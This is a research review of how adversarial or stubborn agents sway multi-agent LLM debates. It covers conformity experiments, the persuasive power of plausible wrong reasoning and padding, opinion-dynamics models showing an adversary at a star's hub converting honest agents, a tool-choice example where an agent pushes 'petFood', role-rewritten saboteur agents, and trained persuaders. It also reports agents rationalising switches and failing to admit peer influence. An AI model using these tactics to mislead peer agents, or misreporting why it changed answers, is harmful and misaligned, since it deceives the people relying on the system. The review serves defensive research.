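Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, ran a similar test with larger models, all from 2024 or earlier. The model under test answered each reasoning problem after six peers had given the same wrong answer. GPT-4o missed 24.4% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, compared with 39.7% for Gemma 2 27B and 10.0% for Llama 3.1 405B. The rate was 95.3% for Qwen2 7B but only 28.9% for the larger Qwen2 72B. Llama 3.1 70B, however, did about as well as the 405B version.

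More recent work by Hao and colleagues confirms the effect of numbers. They chose the answers of four peers and measured the accuracy of a GPT-4o agent that read them. The agent was right on 5.6% of questions when no peer had the correct answer and on only 14.0% when one did, but on 61.2% when two did and 89.2% when three did. Harder questions can't explain the pattern, because the researchers kept the questions the same and controlled the peers' answers.

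These conformity tests are harsher than a debate in one respect. An agent in a debate has already answered the question, and its prompt includes that answer and the reasons for it. The models tested by Zhu and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues saw no earlier answer of their own.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, found that this matters a good deal. They tested three open models with 8 to 10 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They measured a peer's influence as a change in the

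adoption margin = log P(peer's answer) − log P(agent's own earlier answer),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each answer. Labelling a response as the agent's own, without changing a word of it, raised the margin in its favour by 0.75, 1.09 and 1.30 on the three models. A rise of 0.75 roughly doubles the odds of choosing an answer, and a rise of 1.30 multiplies them by about 3.7. So an honest agent's record of its own answer gives it some protection that the conformity tests leave out.

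### Confidence and credentials

Zhu and colleagues also varied the peers' tone while keeping their answer and number fixed. All four models conformed more when the peers sounded certain than when they gave the same answer neutrally. Hesitant peers had less influence on Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but more on Mistral and Qwen2. Sounding sure should therefore help an adversary somewhat, at least against small models of that generation.

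To test the effect of credentials, Batra and colleagues gave each model a question, its own earlier response and one peer's argument for a different answer. A short note in the prompt described the peer as either a tenured professor in the field or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record on similar questions.

| Change in the description of the peer | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
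|---|---|---|---|
| From a poor to a strong track record | +0.56 | +0.88 | +1.91 |
| From a member of the public to a professor | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

The figures are changes in the adoption margin. A good track record had more influence than a title on all three models, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. But the note came from the researchers' prompt. An adversary that controls only its own messages would have to praise its own record, and the models might give that less weight.

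An adversary could instead build a good record first, if the panel handles several questions in one conversation. Weng and colleagues had the six peers answer earlier questions correctly before they all gave a wrong answer to the last one. Nobody told the model under test which answers had been right. On average, the largest models in five series gave up 31.3% of the answers they had got right alone, compared with 23.5% when the peers had no history. Four of the five did worse when the peers had answered earlier questions correctly, and Gemma 2 did better.

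The effect was larger in the reverse order, when the peers began with wrong answers and then gave the correct one. The same models then got 47.2% of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly alone. They can't have been following the peers, who were now right. Weng and colleagues interpret this as distrust of the peers, though reading several rounds of wrong answers might also make a model less accurate.

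### A plausible chain of reasoning

Batra and colleagues deleted either the reasoning or the answer from real debate messages to measure the effect of each. On Qwen3.5-9B, the answer alone raised the adoption margin by 0.59, and the reasoning without its final answer line raised it by 1.31. Reasoning made up 69% of the sum of the two effects on Qwen3.5-9B and 60% on Gemma-4-E4B. These shares may be somewhat too high, because a chain of reasoning usually reveals its answer before the final line.

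Hao and colleagues looked specifically at wrong answers. They assigned each model a correct answer to start from, and one peer presented the same wrong answer in four ways. The table shows how often each model switched to the wrong answer.

| What the peer's message contained | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
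| The answer and general text that does not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and plausible but wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Wrong reasoning about the actual question worked best on all three models. Text that only resembled reasoning helped on GPT-4o but backfired on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A bare claim to be correct had a clear effect only on Qwen3-Plus.

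The rates are not comparable across models, because the researchers drew the questions from cases where GPT-4o agents had given up a correct answer after reading their peers' reasoning. The rates are also much higher than they would be in an ordinary debate. The wrong reasoning was about 100 tokens (words or parts of words) longer than the general text, so some of its advantage may come from length.

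An argument's length seems to matter in *Disagreements in Reasoning* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), where models tried to persuade one another to give up correct answers to MMLU questions. Some of the models could write out long reasoning before they answered, which the other models usually could not see. In one comparison, showing this reasoning to the listener raised the rate of successful persuasion from 46.3% to 65.8%.

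Zhao and colleagues conclude that the thinking was persuasive because it was logically coherent. But when they replaced it with meaningless padding of the same length, the rate still reached 62.3%, so padding produced about four-fifths of the gain. Content still mattered, because thinking taken from a different model, which did not match the rest of the argument, cut the rate to 32.4%. An adversary may gain a lot just by writing more, provided the extra text doesn't contradict its case. This supports Nilayam and colleagues' decision to hold their adversary to the honest agents' length limit.

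The same researchers looked at a model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text as it writes. In one example, a short, confident assertion received an average attention score of 11.1%, while the longer passage of reasoning received 0.39%. They infer that confident phrases sway models more than arguments do.

One example is weak evidence for that. If the scores are averages per token, a passage about 28 times as long as the assertion would receive as much attention in total. High attention to a phrase also doesn't prove that the phrase changed the answer. The deletion test by Batra and colleagues checks this more directly. In that test, the reasoning had more influence than the stated answer, but they did not separate confident phrases from the rest of the reasoning.

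Batra and colleagues also blocked all of the models' attention to their peers' messages. This removed all of the peers' measured influence on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, but only 80% of it on Qwen3.5-9B, which has some layers that carry information forward without attention. An analysis of attention alone would therefore miss part of a peer's influence on models built like Qwen3.5-9B.

### What the agent writes after it switches

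An agent's stated reason for switching may have little to do with why it switched. Batra and colleagues forced agents to answer after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written anything. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that went on to change their answers, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed their answers without reading peers' messages. The gap was similar on Gemma-4-E4B (48.5% against 12.6%) and smaller on Llama-3.1-8B (52.4% against 35.4%).

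In many cases, then, the agent chose the new answer first and justified it afterwards. This may have happened in the buffer-overflow debate, where the agents switched without pointing to any mistake in their earlier answers.

Agents don't reliably report that their peers influenced them. When Weng and colleagues questioned two models about cases where they had gone along with their peers, Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, but Qwen2 72B did so in only 7 of 260. Anyone auditing a debate from its transcript could easily mistake deference for independent reasoning.

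### When agents hold their ground

Reasoning before answering seems to make listeners less likely to accept wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues compared the same models with their thinking mode on and off. Thinking lowered the rate at which the models accepted wrong answers by an average of 7.8 points when persuaders kept their thinking private, and by 29.7 points when persuaders shared it. The most resistant model that Zhang and colleagues tested, QwQ-32B, also reasons at length.

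The test's design may partly explain the size of the benefit from thinking. Zhao and colleagues told listeners to reply with a single letter, so a model with thinking switched off had no room to check the argument it had read. Asking models without a thinking mode to think step by step also helped, but only slightly. The correct option was always A and the target always D, which could make any model that favours A look better than it is.

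Zhao and colleagues also found that models gave in more often on questions of opinion than on questions of fact. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) found that newer models rarely changed their answers on such opinion questions. Panels of two or three agents, including versions of GPT-5.6, debated 50 political and social questions, and the agents' final choices matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

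The instructions did change how often the agents said they strongly agreed. They reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to seek common ground, but in only 9.5% to 19.3% when given hostile instructions. A friendly reply to an adversary therefore does not show that the adversary has persuaded the agent.

Qian's debates used different models and a different design from those of Zhao and colleagues. The agents saw their own earlier answers, and no agent had to defend an assigned position throughout. Some agents may also have agreed from the start, leaving them nothing to change. The result shows that agents can exchange arguments without changing their answers, but not how these models would cope with an adversary on a factual question.

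### Why copies of a model reinforce one another

In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu describe mathematically how peers' messages combine. They assume that a model infers a hidden concept from what it reads, then writes its response from that concept. For a question about sums, the concept might be the rule for addition. Their key assumption is that once the concept and the model are fixed, the response no longer depends on the question or on the other agents' messages.

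Suppose that x is the question, z₁ to zₙ are the responses from the previous round, and θ is a possible concept. The probability that an agent now gives the response z is then proportional to

Σ_θ P(z | θ) × P(x | θ) × P(θ) × [P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)],

where every probability is the agent's own. Without the part in square brackets, this is how the agent would respond alone. The brackets show how the earlier responses shift it toward concepts that make those responses likely.

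With only two concepts, a correct one (θ\*) and a mistaken one (θ′), the agent's odds of inferring the mistaken concept are

(its odds from the question alone) × (the ratio P(zⱼ | θ′) ÷ P(zⱼ | θ\*) for each response zⱼ, all multiplied together).

Suppose an agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the correct concept, and each wrong response is twice as likely under the mistaken one. After three such responses the odds are 9 to 8, so the correct concept is still more likely. After four they are 9 to 16, and the mistaken concept is more likely. A single response that is ten times as likely under the mistaken concept would also be enough to reverse the odds. The formula thus accounts for three of the causes. The agent's uncertainty sets the starting odds, the number of peers sets the number of ratios, and a more convincing argument has a larger ratio.

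Estornell and Liu prove three results from these assumptions.

- If all the agents are identical, the chance that the leading concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1 as the number of agents grows.
- If more and more responses point to the same concept, that concept alone eventually determines the next response, and the question and any dissenting responses stop mattering.
- If some of the agents share a misconception, the panel's expected accuracy at the end of the debate falls as their number rises. Here, a misconception means that the agent finds a particular wrong concept a better fit than the right one for more than half of the questions that the right one generates.

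The third result suggests that an adversary would do best to choose a wrong answer that the honest agents already half believe. Adding agents may not protect the debate, because models trained on similar data are likely to share misconceptions.

The first two results describe what happens as numbers grow without limit, but real panels often have three to five agents. The formula also treats every response as separate evidence, although copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. It has no obvious way to account for who sent a message, so it does not explain why Batra and colleagues found that identical text had more influence when the prompt labelled it as the agent's own.

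Their debates drifted toward the initial majority, as predicted, even with three agents. When the agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, they settled on the initial majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. The share of questions on which the agents were unanimously wrong was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher when they debated than when they reconsidered alone.

Batra and colleagues express the loss of independence as an effective number of voters,

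n = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the three agents' correctness. If they are right and wrong independently, ρ is 0 and n is 3. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and n is 1. On questions that had divided the agents at first, n fell to between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate. It was between 1.70 and 2.10 when the agents reconsidered without communicating. Three debating agents that agreed on one of these questions therefore provided little more evidence than one.

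### When the listener is a judge

In some debates, a judge chooses between two answers instead of the agents voting. Like the agents, the judge listens to the arguments, but it has no earlier answer to defend and no peers to follow.

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested whether a model would choose a forcefully argued wrong answer over a plainly stated correct one. They gave one agent the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question and told it to explain the answer neutrally, without persuasive techniques. They gave another agent a wrong answer and told it to argue forcefully and admit no doubt. Each wrote a single message within the same word limit, and neither could reply to the other. A third copy of the same model read both messages in random order, picked one and rated its confidence. They tested five open models with 3 to 14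 billion parameters.

They count the share of questions on which the judge picks the wrong answer, and also weight each choice by the judge's confidence:

weighted override rate = (total confidence of the wrong choices) ÷ (total confidence of all choices).

If a judge is wrong on 20 of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.5 and right on the other 80 with a confidence of 0.8, the plain rate is 20% and the weighted rate is 10 ÷ 74, or about 13.5%. A judge that is more confident when it is wrong than when it is right would have a weighted rate above its plain rate.

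Agarwal and Khanna found that the wrong side could persuade the judge, often with high confidence, even when both were small models. Most judges did best with a message limit of between 90 and 120 words. Shorter limits may have left the correct side too little room to explain itself, and longer ones gave the wrong side more room for rhetoric.

Both rates include questions that the judge would have got wrong without reading any argument, so persuasion does not explain all of these errors. TruthfulQA consists of questions that are easy to get wrong. In one example, the question asks for the second word in the name of a Spanish football club that wears black and white and helped to found La Liga. The answer is Real Unión, and the wrong side argues for Real Madrid, which a judge might well choose anyway because it is more famous.

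Khan, Hughes and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The two results are compatible because Khan and colleagues gave each answer an advocate trying to win, so greater persuasive skill also helped the correct side, whereas Agarwal and Khanna gave that skill only to the wrong side. Their experiment shows what happens when a forceful advocate faces a restrained one, but it can't show whether persuasion favours falsehood when both sides argue equally hard.

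What the judge knows also matters. Qian reports that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found debate helped a judge more than direct questioning did when the debaters could read a source text the judge could not see. Without that advantage, the results were mixed, and more turns of debate brought no significant benefit.

A panel with an adversary is in some ways closer to the unequal contest. The adversary has instructions to win, while the honest agents are told only to answer correctly and to treat their peers' responses as advice. The honest agents do give reasons for their answers, and unlike the correct side in Agarwal and Khanna's debates, they can respond to the adversary in the next round. But if each honest agent reads the adversary's case before anyone has rebutted it, some may switch answers before they see a rebuttal.

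## How one fixed opinion spreads over rounds and networks

Honest agents revise their answers during a debate, but an adversary keeps to the target answer in every round. That alone can give it influence, because the others may keep moving toward its answer. How far they move also depends on whose messages they read. In most of the debates described so far, every agent read every other agent's messages, but developers can also arrange agents in a chain or send all messages through one central agent.

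*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali et al., 2026) studies both effects with the Friedkin-Johnsen model (1990), which describes how people in a group change their opinions.

### The update rule

In this model, an agent's belief is a set of probabilities, one for each answer option. After each exchange, agent i's new belief is a weighted average of its starting belief, its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it reads:

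bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢ sᵢ + (1 − γᵢ) αᵢ bᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ(t)

Here sᵢ is the agent's starting belief and bᵢ(t) is its belief in round t. The other symbols are weights between 0 and 1.

- γᵢ is the agent's attachment to its starting belief. At 1 the agent never moves, and at 0 the starting belief has no further pull on it.
- αᵢ is the agent's inertia, meaning the share of the remaining weight that goes to its current belief.
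- wᵢⱼ is the attention that agent i gives to agent j. Each agent's attention weights add up to 1.

With γ = 1/3 and α = 1/2, for example, an agent's starting belief, its current belief and its peers' average belief each get a third of the weight. If the agent first gave the target 0%, now gives it 12%, and its peers give it 60% on average, its next belief in the target is (0 + 12 + 60) ÷ 3 = 24%.

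Inertia holds an agent at its latest belief, which may already have moved toward the adversary's, while attachment pulls it back toward its initial belief. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) sets out the classical form of the model, which has a weight for attachment but no separate weight for inertia.

### Why one agent that never moves can convert the others

Suppose that the honest agents have no attachment to their starting beliefs (γ = 0) and some inertia (α between 0 and 1), and that the adversary always gives the target a probability of 1. Let dᵢ be the total probability that honest agent i gives to all the other answers, which is its distance from the adversary. The adversary's own distance is 0, so it adds nothing to the sum:

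dᵢ(t+1) = α dᵢ(t) + (1 − α) × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ dⱼ(t), where j runs over the honest peers only.

In a complete network, where every agent reads every other, let w be the attention that each honest agent gives to the adversary. The honest peers share the remaining 1 − w. If D(t) is the largest distance in round t, no honest agent's distance in the next round can exceed

[1 − (1 − α)w] × D(t).

The factor in square brackets is below 1, so all the distances shrink toward zero. Giving the adversary less attention only makes this slower.

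With three honest agents, α = 0.5 and w = 1/3, the factor is 5/6. If the honest agents start with no belief in the target, their belief in it rises to 31% after two exchanges, 52% after four and 84% after ten. Many debate studies use only two exchanges, so a debate may well end before the honest agents fully adopt the target.

The adversary doesn't have to reach every agent directly. Once beliefs have settled, the distance between the adversary and the honest agent furthest from it is the average of that agent's peers' distances. None of those distances is larger, so all the peers must be equally far away, and the same goes for their peers. If this chain leads to the adversary, whose distance is 0, then the largest distance is 0 and every honest agent shares the adversary's belief.

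Without an adversary, honest agents of this kind would settle on a weighted average of their starting beliefs. If an adversary never changes its opinion, they settle on that opinion instead, even if they all started with the correct answer.

### What attachment changes

Honest agents that keep some attachment don't converge on the adversary's belief. To find where they end up, set the new belief equal to the current one, collect the terms for the agent's own belief on the left and divide. This gives

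bᵢ\* = (1 − ψ) sᵢ + ψ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼ bⱼ\*, with ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) ÷ (1 − α + γα),

where the star marks a settled belief. ψ is the agent's susceptibility, its overall weight on its peers. An agent that divides its weight equally among its starting belief, current belief and peers has ψ = 0.5.

If an agent's attachment γ is 0, ψ is 1 whatever its inertia α, so inertia gives lasting protection only to an agent that also has some attachment. With γ = 0.1, for example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers ψ from 0.82 to 0.47.

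Abedini and colleagues suggest that developers can raise α by prompting agents to examine their peers' claims critically, and raise γ by giving agents strict instructions or a verified database. By their formula, critical reading alone would delay a takeover but not prevent it. Attachment to an initial answer also makes it harder for peers to correct an agent that started with a wrong one.

### The adversary's share of the final belief

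Abedini and colleagues measure the adversary's influence as its share of the average settled belief of all N agents. They compare a complete network with a star, in which one agent, the hub, exchanges messages with all the others, and the others, called leaves, communicate only with the hub. If the adversary never moves and all honest agents have the same susceptibility, its share is

- hub of a star: 1/N + (N − 1)ψ ÷ N
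- complete network: 1/N + w(N − 1)ψ ÷ [N(1 − ψ(1 − w))]
- leaf of a star: 1/N + wψ(1 + (N − 2)ψ) ÷ [N(1 − ψ²(1 − w))]

In the complete network, w is the attention each honest agent gives to the adversary. When the adversary is a leaf, w is the attention the hub gives to it. The formula for an adversary at the hub doesn't include w, because the leaves have no other agent to read.

Take four agents with ψ = 0.5 and w = 1/3, and suppose that the honest agents begin with no belief in the target. In the complete network they all end with the same belief x, which must satisfy

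x = 0.5 × (1/3 + 2/3 × x), so x = 0.25.

The average over all four agents is (1 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 4 = 0.4375. If the adversary is at the hub, each leaf ends at 0.5 and the average is 0.625. If the adversary is at a leaf, the honest hub ends at 0.2, the two honest leaves end at 0.1, and the average is 0.35.

All three averages include the adversary's own belief, which is 1 by assumption and so contributes 0.25 even if ψ is 0 and no honest agent moves. The next table therefore adds the average over the honest agents alone, and the susceptibility at which each average passes one half.

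| Adversary's position | Share, all four agents | Average, honest agents only | ψ at which the share passes ½ | ψ at which the honest average passes ½ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Complete network | 0.4375 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

Abedini and colleagues say the adversary dominates once its share exceeds one half. By that standard, it dominates this complete network at ψ = 0.6, but the honest agents' own average reaches one half only at ψ = 0.75.

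The distinction also matters when the size of the network changes. If honest agents with ψ = 0.5 divide their attention equally, their average belief in the target falls from 0.25 in a complete network of four agents to 0.125 in one of eight. With the adversary at the hub, the honest agents' average stays at ψ, or 0.5, however many leaves there are. The adversary's share at the hub falls as the network grows, but only because its own belief counts for less in the average.

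Adding agents to the complete network also doesn't help if the adversary keeps a third of everyone's attention, for instance by writing more persuasively than the rest. The honest agents' average then stays at 0.25 at any network size. Abedini and colleagues therefore also tried a defence that lowers w by attaching trust scores to messages.

### Average belief and votes

Each agent on a panel normally votes for the answer it finds most likely. Three honest agents that each give the adversary's target answer a 25% probability and the correct answer 75% will all vote for the correct answer. If their susceptibility rises from 0.74 to 0.76, their belief in the target rises above one half and all three votes change at once.

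The average can also hide differences between agents. If two honest agents assign the target a probability of 55% and the third assigns it 0%, their average belief is 37%, but two of the three vote for the target.

The honest agents' initial confidence also matters. Suppose the question has five options and each honest agent starts with 40% on the correct answer and 15% on each of the others. In the complete network above, a quarter of each honest agent's final belief comes from the adversary and three quarters from the starting beliefs. The correct answer ends at 30% and the target at 36%, so every honest agent switches. If they had started with 50% on the correct answer and 12.5% on each of the others, they would have kept the correct answer, 37.5% to 34.4%.

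### How well the equation fits real debates

Abedini and colleagues tested the model on debates among copies of six language models: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-235B, MiniMax-M2.5 and Ministral 3 14B. They used 100 questions from CommonsenseQA and 100 from ToolBench, a benchmark in which a model picks the right software tool for a request. They made the ToolBench questions multiple choice, giving the tools' names but not their full descriptions.

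The agents first answered alone, then debated for ten rounds, reporting a probability for each of the five options every time. The researchers later fitted the update rule's weights to these reported beliefs. The agents didn't use the rule themselves.

The fitted equation matched the models' reported beliefs closely. R², the share of the variation in those beliefs that the equation accounts for, ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across the models and datasets. Gemini 3 Flash followed the equation most closely and Ministral 3 14B least. When the researchers fitted the weights on rounds 0 to 7 only and predicted rounds 8 to 10, R² ranged from 0.766 to 0.968.

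The last rounds may be fairly easy to predict, because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds. Simply predicting no change after round 7 might also do well.

A more serious concern is that Abedini and colleagues used the prompts to instruct honest agents how far to shift their beliefs, depending on each agent's assigned level of agreeableness. Highly agreeable agents had to shift by 70% to 80% toward a peer that gave reasons. Moderately agreeable agents had to shift by 30% to 40%, and only if a peer had exposed a real gap in their reasoning. An averaging equation should fit agents told to move part of the way toward their peers, so the result is weaker evidence about agents with ordinary debate prompts.

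The agents also report their own beliefs, and an agent that assigns an answer a probability of 0.8 would not necessarily give that answer in 80% of repeated attempts. The test covers only multiple-choice questions, where a belief is a short list of numbers. It is less clear what the equation would average when agents write a program or a plan.

Other studies give the model partial support. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the LLMs it tested were largely consistent with the model, with Mistral Large the exception. The Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek V3 agents also fitted the simpler DeGroot model, in which agents have no attachment to their starting beliefs. If agents truly behaved that way, one agent with a fixed opinion could bring the others fully to its view.

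The Friedkin-Johnsen model averages opinions, so it cannot move agents outside the range of their initial opinions. If two agents both assign an answer 60% probability, the model keeps them at 60% however long they talk, although each might reasonably become more confident on learning that the other agrees. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that some model families do move outside this range. Estornell and Liu's formula allows for this because it multiplies the evidence from each response.

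Attention weights fitted on one network may not carry over to another. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) points out that the fitted weights combine the effects of the agents' own traits and the network's shape. A developer who measured susceptibility in a complete network could therefore get a misleading forecast for a star network.

Attachment to starting beliefs may help even when no agent is dishonest. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), agents put their numerical beliefs into words for one another, and every model distorted them somewhat. Llama models, for example, shifted them downward. Without attachment, these distortions could build up over the rounds into a confident wrong consensus. Agents with attachment drifted much less.

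### Attacks from the hub, a leaf and a complete network

To compare positions, Abedini and colleagues used six agents, one of them an adversary with instructions to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. They kept only the questions that every honest agent answered correctly at the end of a debate without an adversary. Their attack success rate is

(initially correct honest answers that end wrong) ÷ (all honest answers to those questions).

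The rate counts any wrong answer, so it does not measure how often honest agents chose the adversary's target. Without an adversary, the rate was between 0% and 14%, depending on the model and dataset.

On average, the adversary succeeded in 65% of cases when it was at the hub, 33% in the complete network and 24% when it was at a leaf. The table shows each model's average across both datasets and four combinations of traits, calculated from the published results.

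| Model | Hub | Complete network | Leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |

The positions rank in the order the equation predicts, and this order holds for all six models on average. This is fairly weak support for the equation, since almost any theory would predict that an adversary does best when the other agents can read nobody else. When the adversary is at the hub, each honest leaf reads only the adversary and never learns that four other agents gave the same correct answer.

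Abedini and colleagues note that star networks are common in systems where one agent directs the others. A fully connected panel could also become like a star if all its members read summaries from a single agent.

In one published debate, an adversary at a leaf won over the whole panel. The agents had to choose a tool to send a text message and check the balance of a messaging account, and the correct choice was SMS_v2. The adversary argued for petFood, claiming that the obvious name was a trap and that petFood was the messaging tool's real internal name. All five honest agents, copies of Gemini 3 Flash, started with SMS_v2. The hub switched in the first round and the four honest leaves in the second, although none of those leaves had read a message from the adversary. The panel then stayed with petFood until the tenth round.

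The opinion spread from the adversary through the hub to the leaves, as the model describes, but it spread surprisingly fast. The hub reported an 80% belief in petFood after one exchange. If the hub had given its five peers equal attention, and the honest ones had about 10% on petFood, the equation would have allowed at most 28%. To reach 80%, the hub had to give the adversary more than three quarters of its attention. The equal weights in the worked example may therefore greatly understate the influence of a single inventive argument.

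The agents' traits had large effects, though not always in the direction the model predicts. The results table labels one trait "stubbornness", but the pattern of settings suggests that higher values mean greater agreeableness. In the complete network, highly agreeable copies of Gemini 3 Flash gave up 88% to 97% of answers, and moderately agreeable copies gave up 16% to 63%. Highly agreeable copies of GPT-OSS-120B instead gave up fewer answers (2% to 8%) than moderately agreeable ones (10% to 18%), and GPT-5 mini showed the same reversal.

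A likely reason is that an agreeable agent in a complete network mostly agrees with the majority, since each honest agent there reads four honest peers and one adversary. When the adversary was at the hub of a star, and so was the only peer the other agents read, highly agreeable copies of GPT-OSS-120B gave up 90% to 99% of their answers. The equation can't produce this reversal, because in it greater susceptibility always increases the adversary's share. Hao and colleagues' results with GPT-4o also suggest a threshold, since accuracy jumped once two of the four peers were correct.

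Abedini and colleagues also varied the number of agents from four to eight. Larger networks generally lowered the attack success rate but did not remove the adversary's advantage at the hub. Any reduction there must come from something outside the model, since honest leaves that read only the adversary should not benefit from additional leaves.

### When the central agent is honest

An earlier study seems to support central control. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one faulty agent into each of six multi-agent systems, which they sorted into three types, and measured how much performance fell.

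- In a linear system, each agent passes its work to the next. Performance fell by 23.7 points.
- In a flat system, agents exchange messages as equals. Performance fell by 10.5 points.
- In a hierarchical system, one agent stands above others that discuss the task. Performance fell by 5.5 points.

This does not contradict the results for the star, because the faulty agent was never at the top of the hierarchy. It was a debater or problem-solver, and another agent acted as judge or critic and produced the final output, so its position was closer to a leaf than to the hub. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy's strength to the top agent seeing several versions of the answer, but an adversary at the top could ignore them.

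The researchers made agents faulty either by rewriting their roles so that they made subtle errors or by inserting errors into their messages. Neither method pushed the system toward a chosen answer. The average loss was 22.6 points on code, 9.9 on mathematics and 4.7 on translation. In a few cases the errors helped. For example, a system with two debaters and a judge, running on GPT-3.5, did up to 12.1% better at evaluating texts.

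The ranking rests on only two systems of each type, so differences in roles, prompts and number of agents could explain part of it. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also out of date. Rewriting the agent's role lowered performance by 11.4 points with GPT-3.5 and 18.2 points with GPT-4o. The drop was smaller with GPT-3.5 partly because its agents gradually lost track of their instructions to make errors, so more capable models may sabotage more effectively.

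More recent studies show that no network shape is safest against every kind of fault. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examined message failures without an adversary. Flat systems still completed 53.0% of tasks, compared with 3.3% for sequential systems and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. In sequential and hierarchical systems, a fault could cut off the only path by which evidence reached later agents, while flat systems had a second, direct path. The second path did not help when both paths carried information from the same faulty source.

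The effect of a network's shape also depends on the task. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) measured how often agents carried out harmful requests. On one set of computer tasks, the rate was 4.5% for a single agent, 9.1% for a star, 13.6% for a mesh (where all agents are connected), and 15.9% for a chain. On a set of web-browsing tasks, however, the mesh carried out fewer harmful requests than a single agent, because most requests were refused at the planning stage. These tests measured refusals, so they are weak evidence about which network would best protect a correct answer in a debate.

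NetSafe (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also studied how misinformation spreads through networks of different shapes. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) describes two kinds of measure in NetSafe. Static measures depend only on the graph, while dynamic measures record what happens during an attack, such as a fall in task performance. Static measures can't show differences between models in the same network, which can be large. In Abedini and colleagues' tests on a complete network, GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 9% of answers and Ministral 3 14B abandoned 67%.

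### A stubborn honest agent at the hub

Ju and colleagues also tested network position in their game where the insider only has to prevent agreement. They placed five honest agents and one insider in six networks. The insider had trained only in a complete network of four. In the comparison games, a neutral agent replaced the insider. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed within 20 rounds.

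| Network and insider's position | No attack | With the insider |
|---|---|---|
| Complete network | 38.4% | 17.7% |
| Ring | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Chain, in the middle | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| Chain, at the end | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| Star, at the hub | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Star, at a leaf | 80.4% | 88.1% |

An insider at the hub almost eliminated agreement, which fell by about 22 points. Agreement fell by a similar amount in the complete network, where results varied widely between runs. In the ring and in the middle of the chain, the insider had only two neighbours, and the honest agents struggled to agree even without an attack.

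The insider failed at the end of the chain and at a leaf of the star. At the end of the chain, there was almost no agreement left for it to prevent. In the star, the honest agent at the hub was instructed to be stubborn, and Ju and colleagues conclude that one well-connected agent that does not change its position can neutralise the insider.

A possible explanation from the Friedkin-Johnsen model is that a hub that doesn't move draws the leaves toward its own position, as an adversary there would. This may also be why agreement in that network was 80.4% without an attack, compared with 24.1% when a neutral agent was at the hub. Any position counts as success in this game, so the honest agents lose nothing by following the hub. In a debate with one correct answer, a stubborn hub would spread its starting answer whether or not it was right.

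## Agents trained to persuade the group

During training, an adversary tries out messages, the training program records how listeners react, and the adversary becomes more likely to write messages like those that worked. An adversary that works from instructions alone doesn't learn which of its arguments succeed. In the strongest result so far, Ju and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter adversary that cut the accuracy of three larger honest agents from 68.9% to 25.4%. The best earlier persuader cut the same agents' accuracy to 42.8%.

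### Persuaders trained on a single listener

Most trained persuaders have practised on one listener at a time. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, used simple facts paired with false replacements, such as the claim that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris when he in fact worked in Munich. (They are a different group from the one behind *Persuasion from Within*.) The persuader writes a message for the false claim, the listener reads it and answers, and

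persuasion success rate = (facts on which the listener gives the false answer) ÷ (all facts).

Before any training, four models took turns as persuader and listener. Even the best persuader struggled to exceed a 50% success rate, and the models tended to repeat the same few tactics. Success also dropped when the researchers reworded the question they asked the listener, so the persuasion was often shallow.

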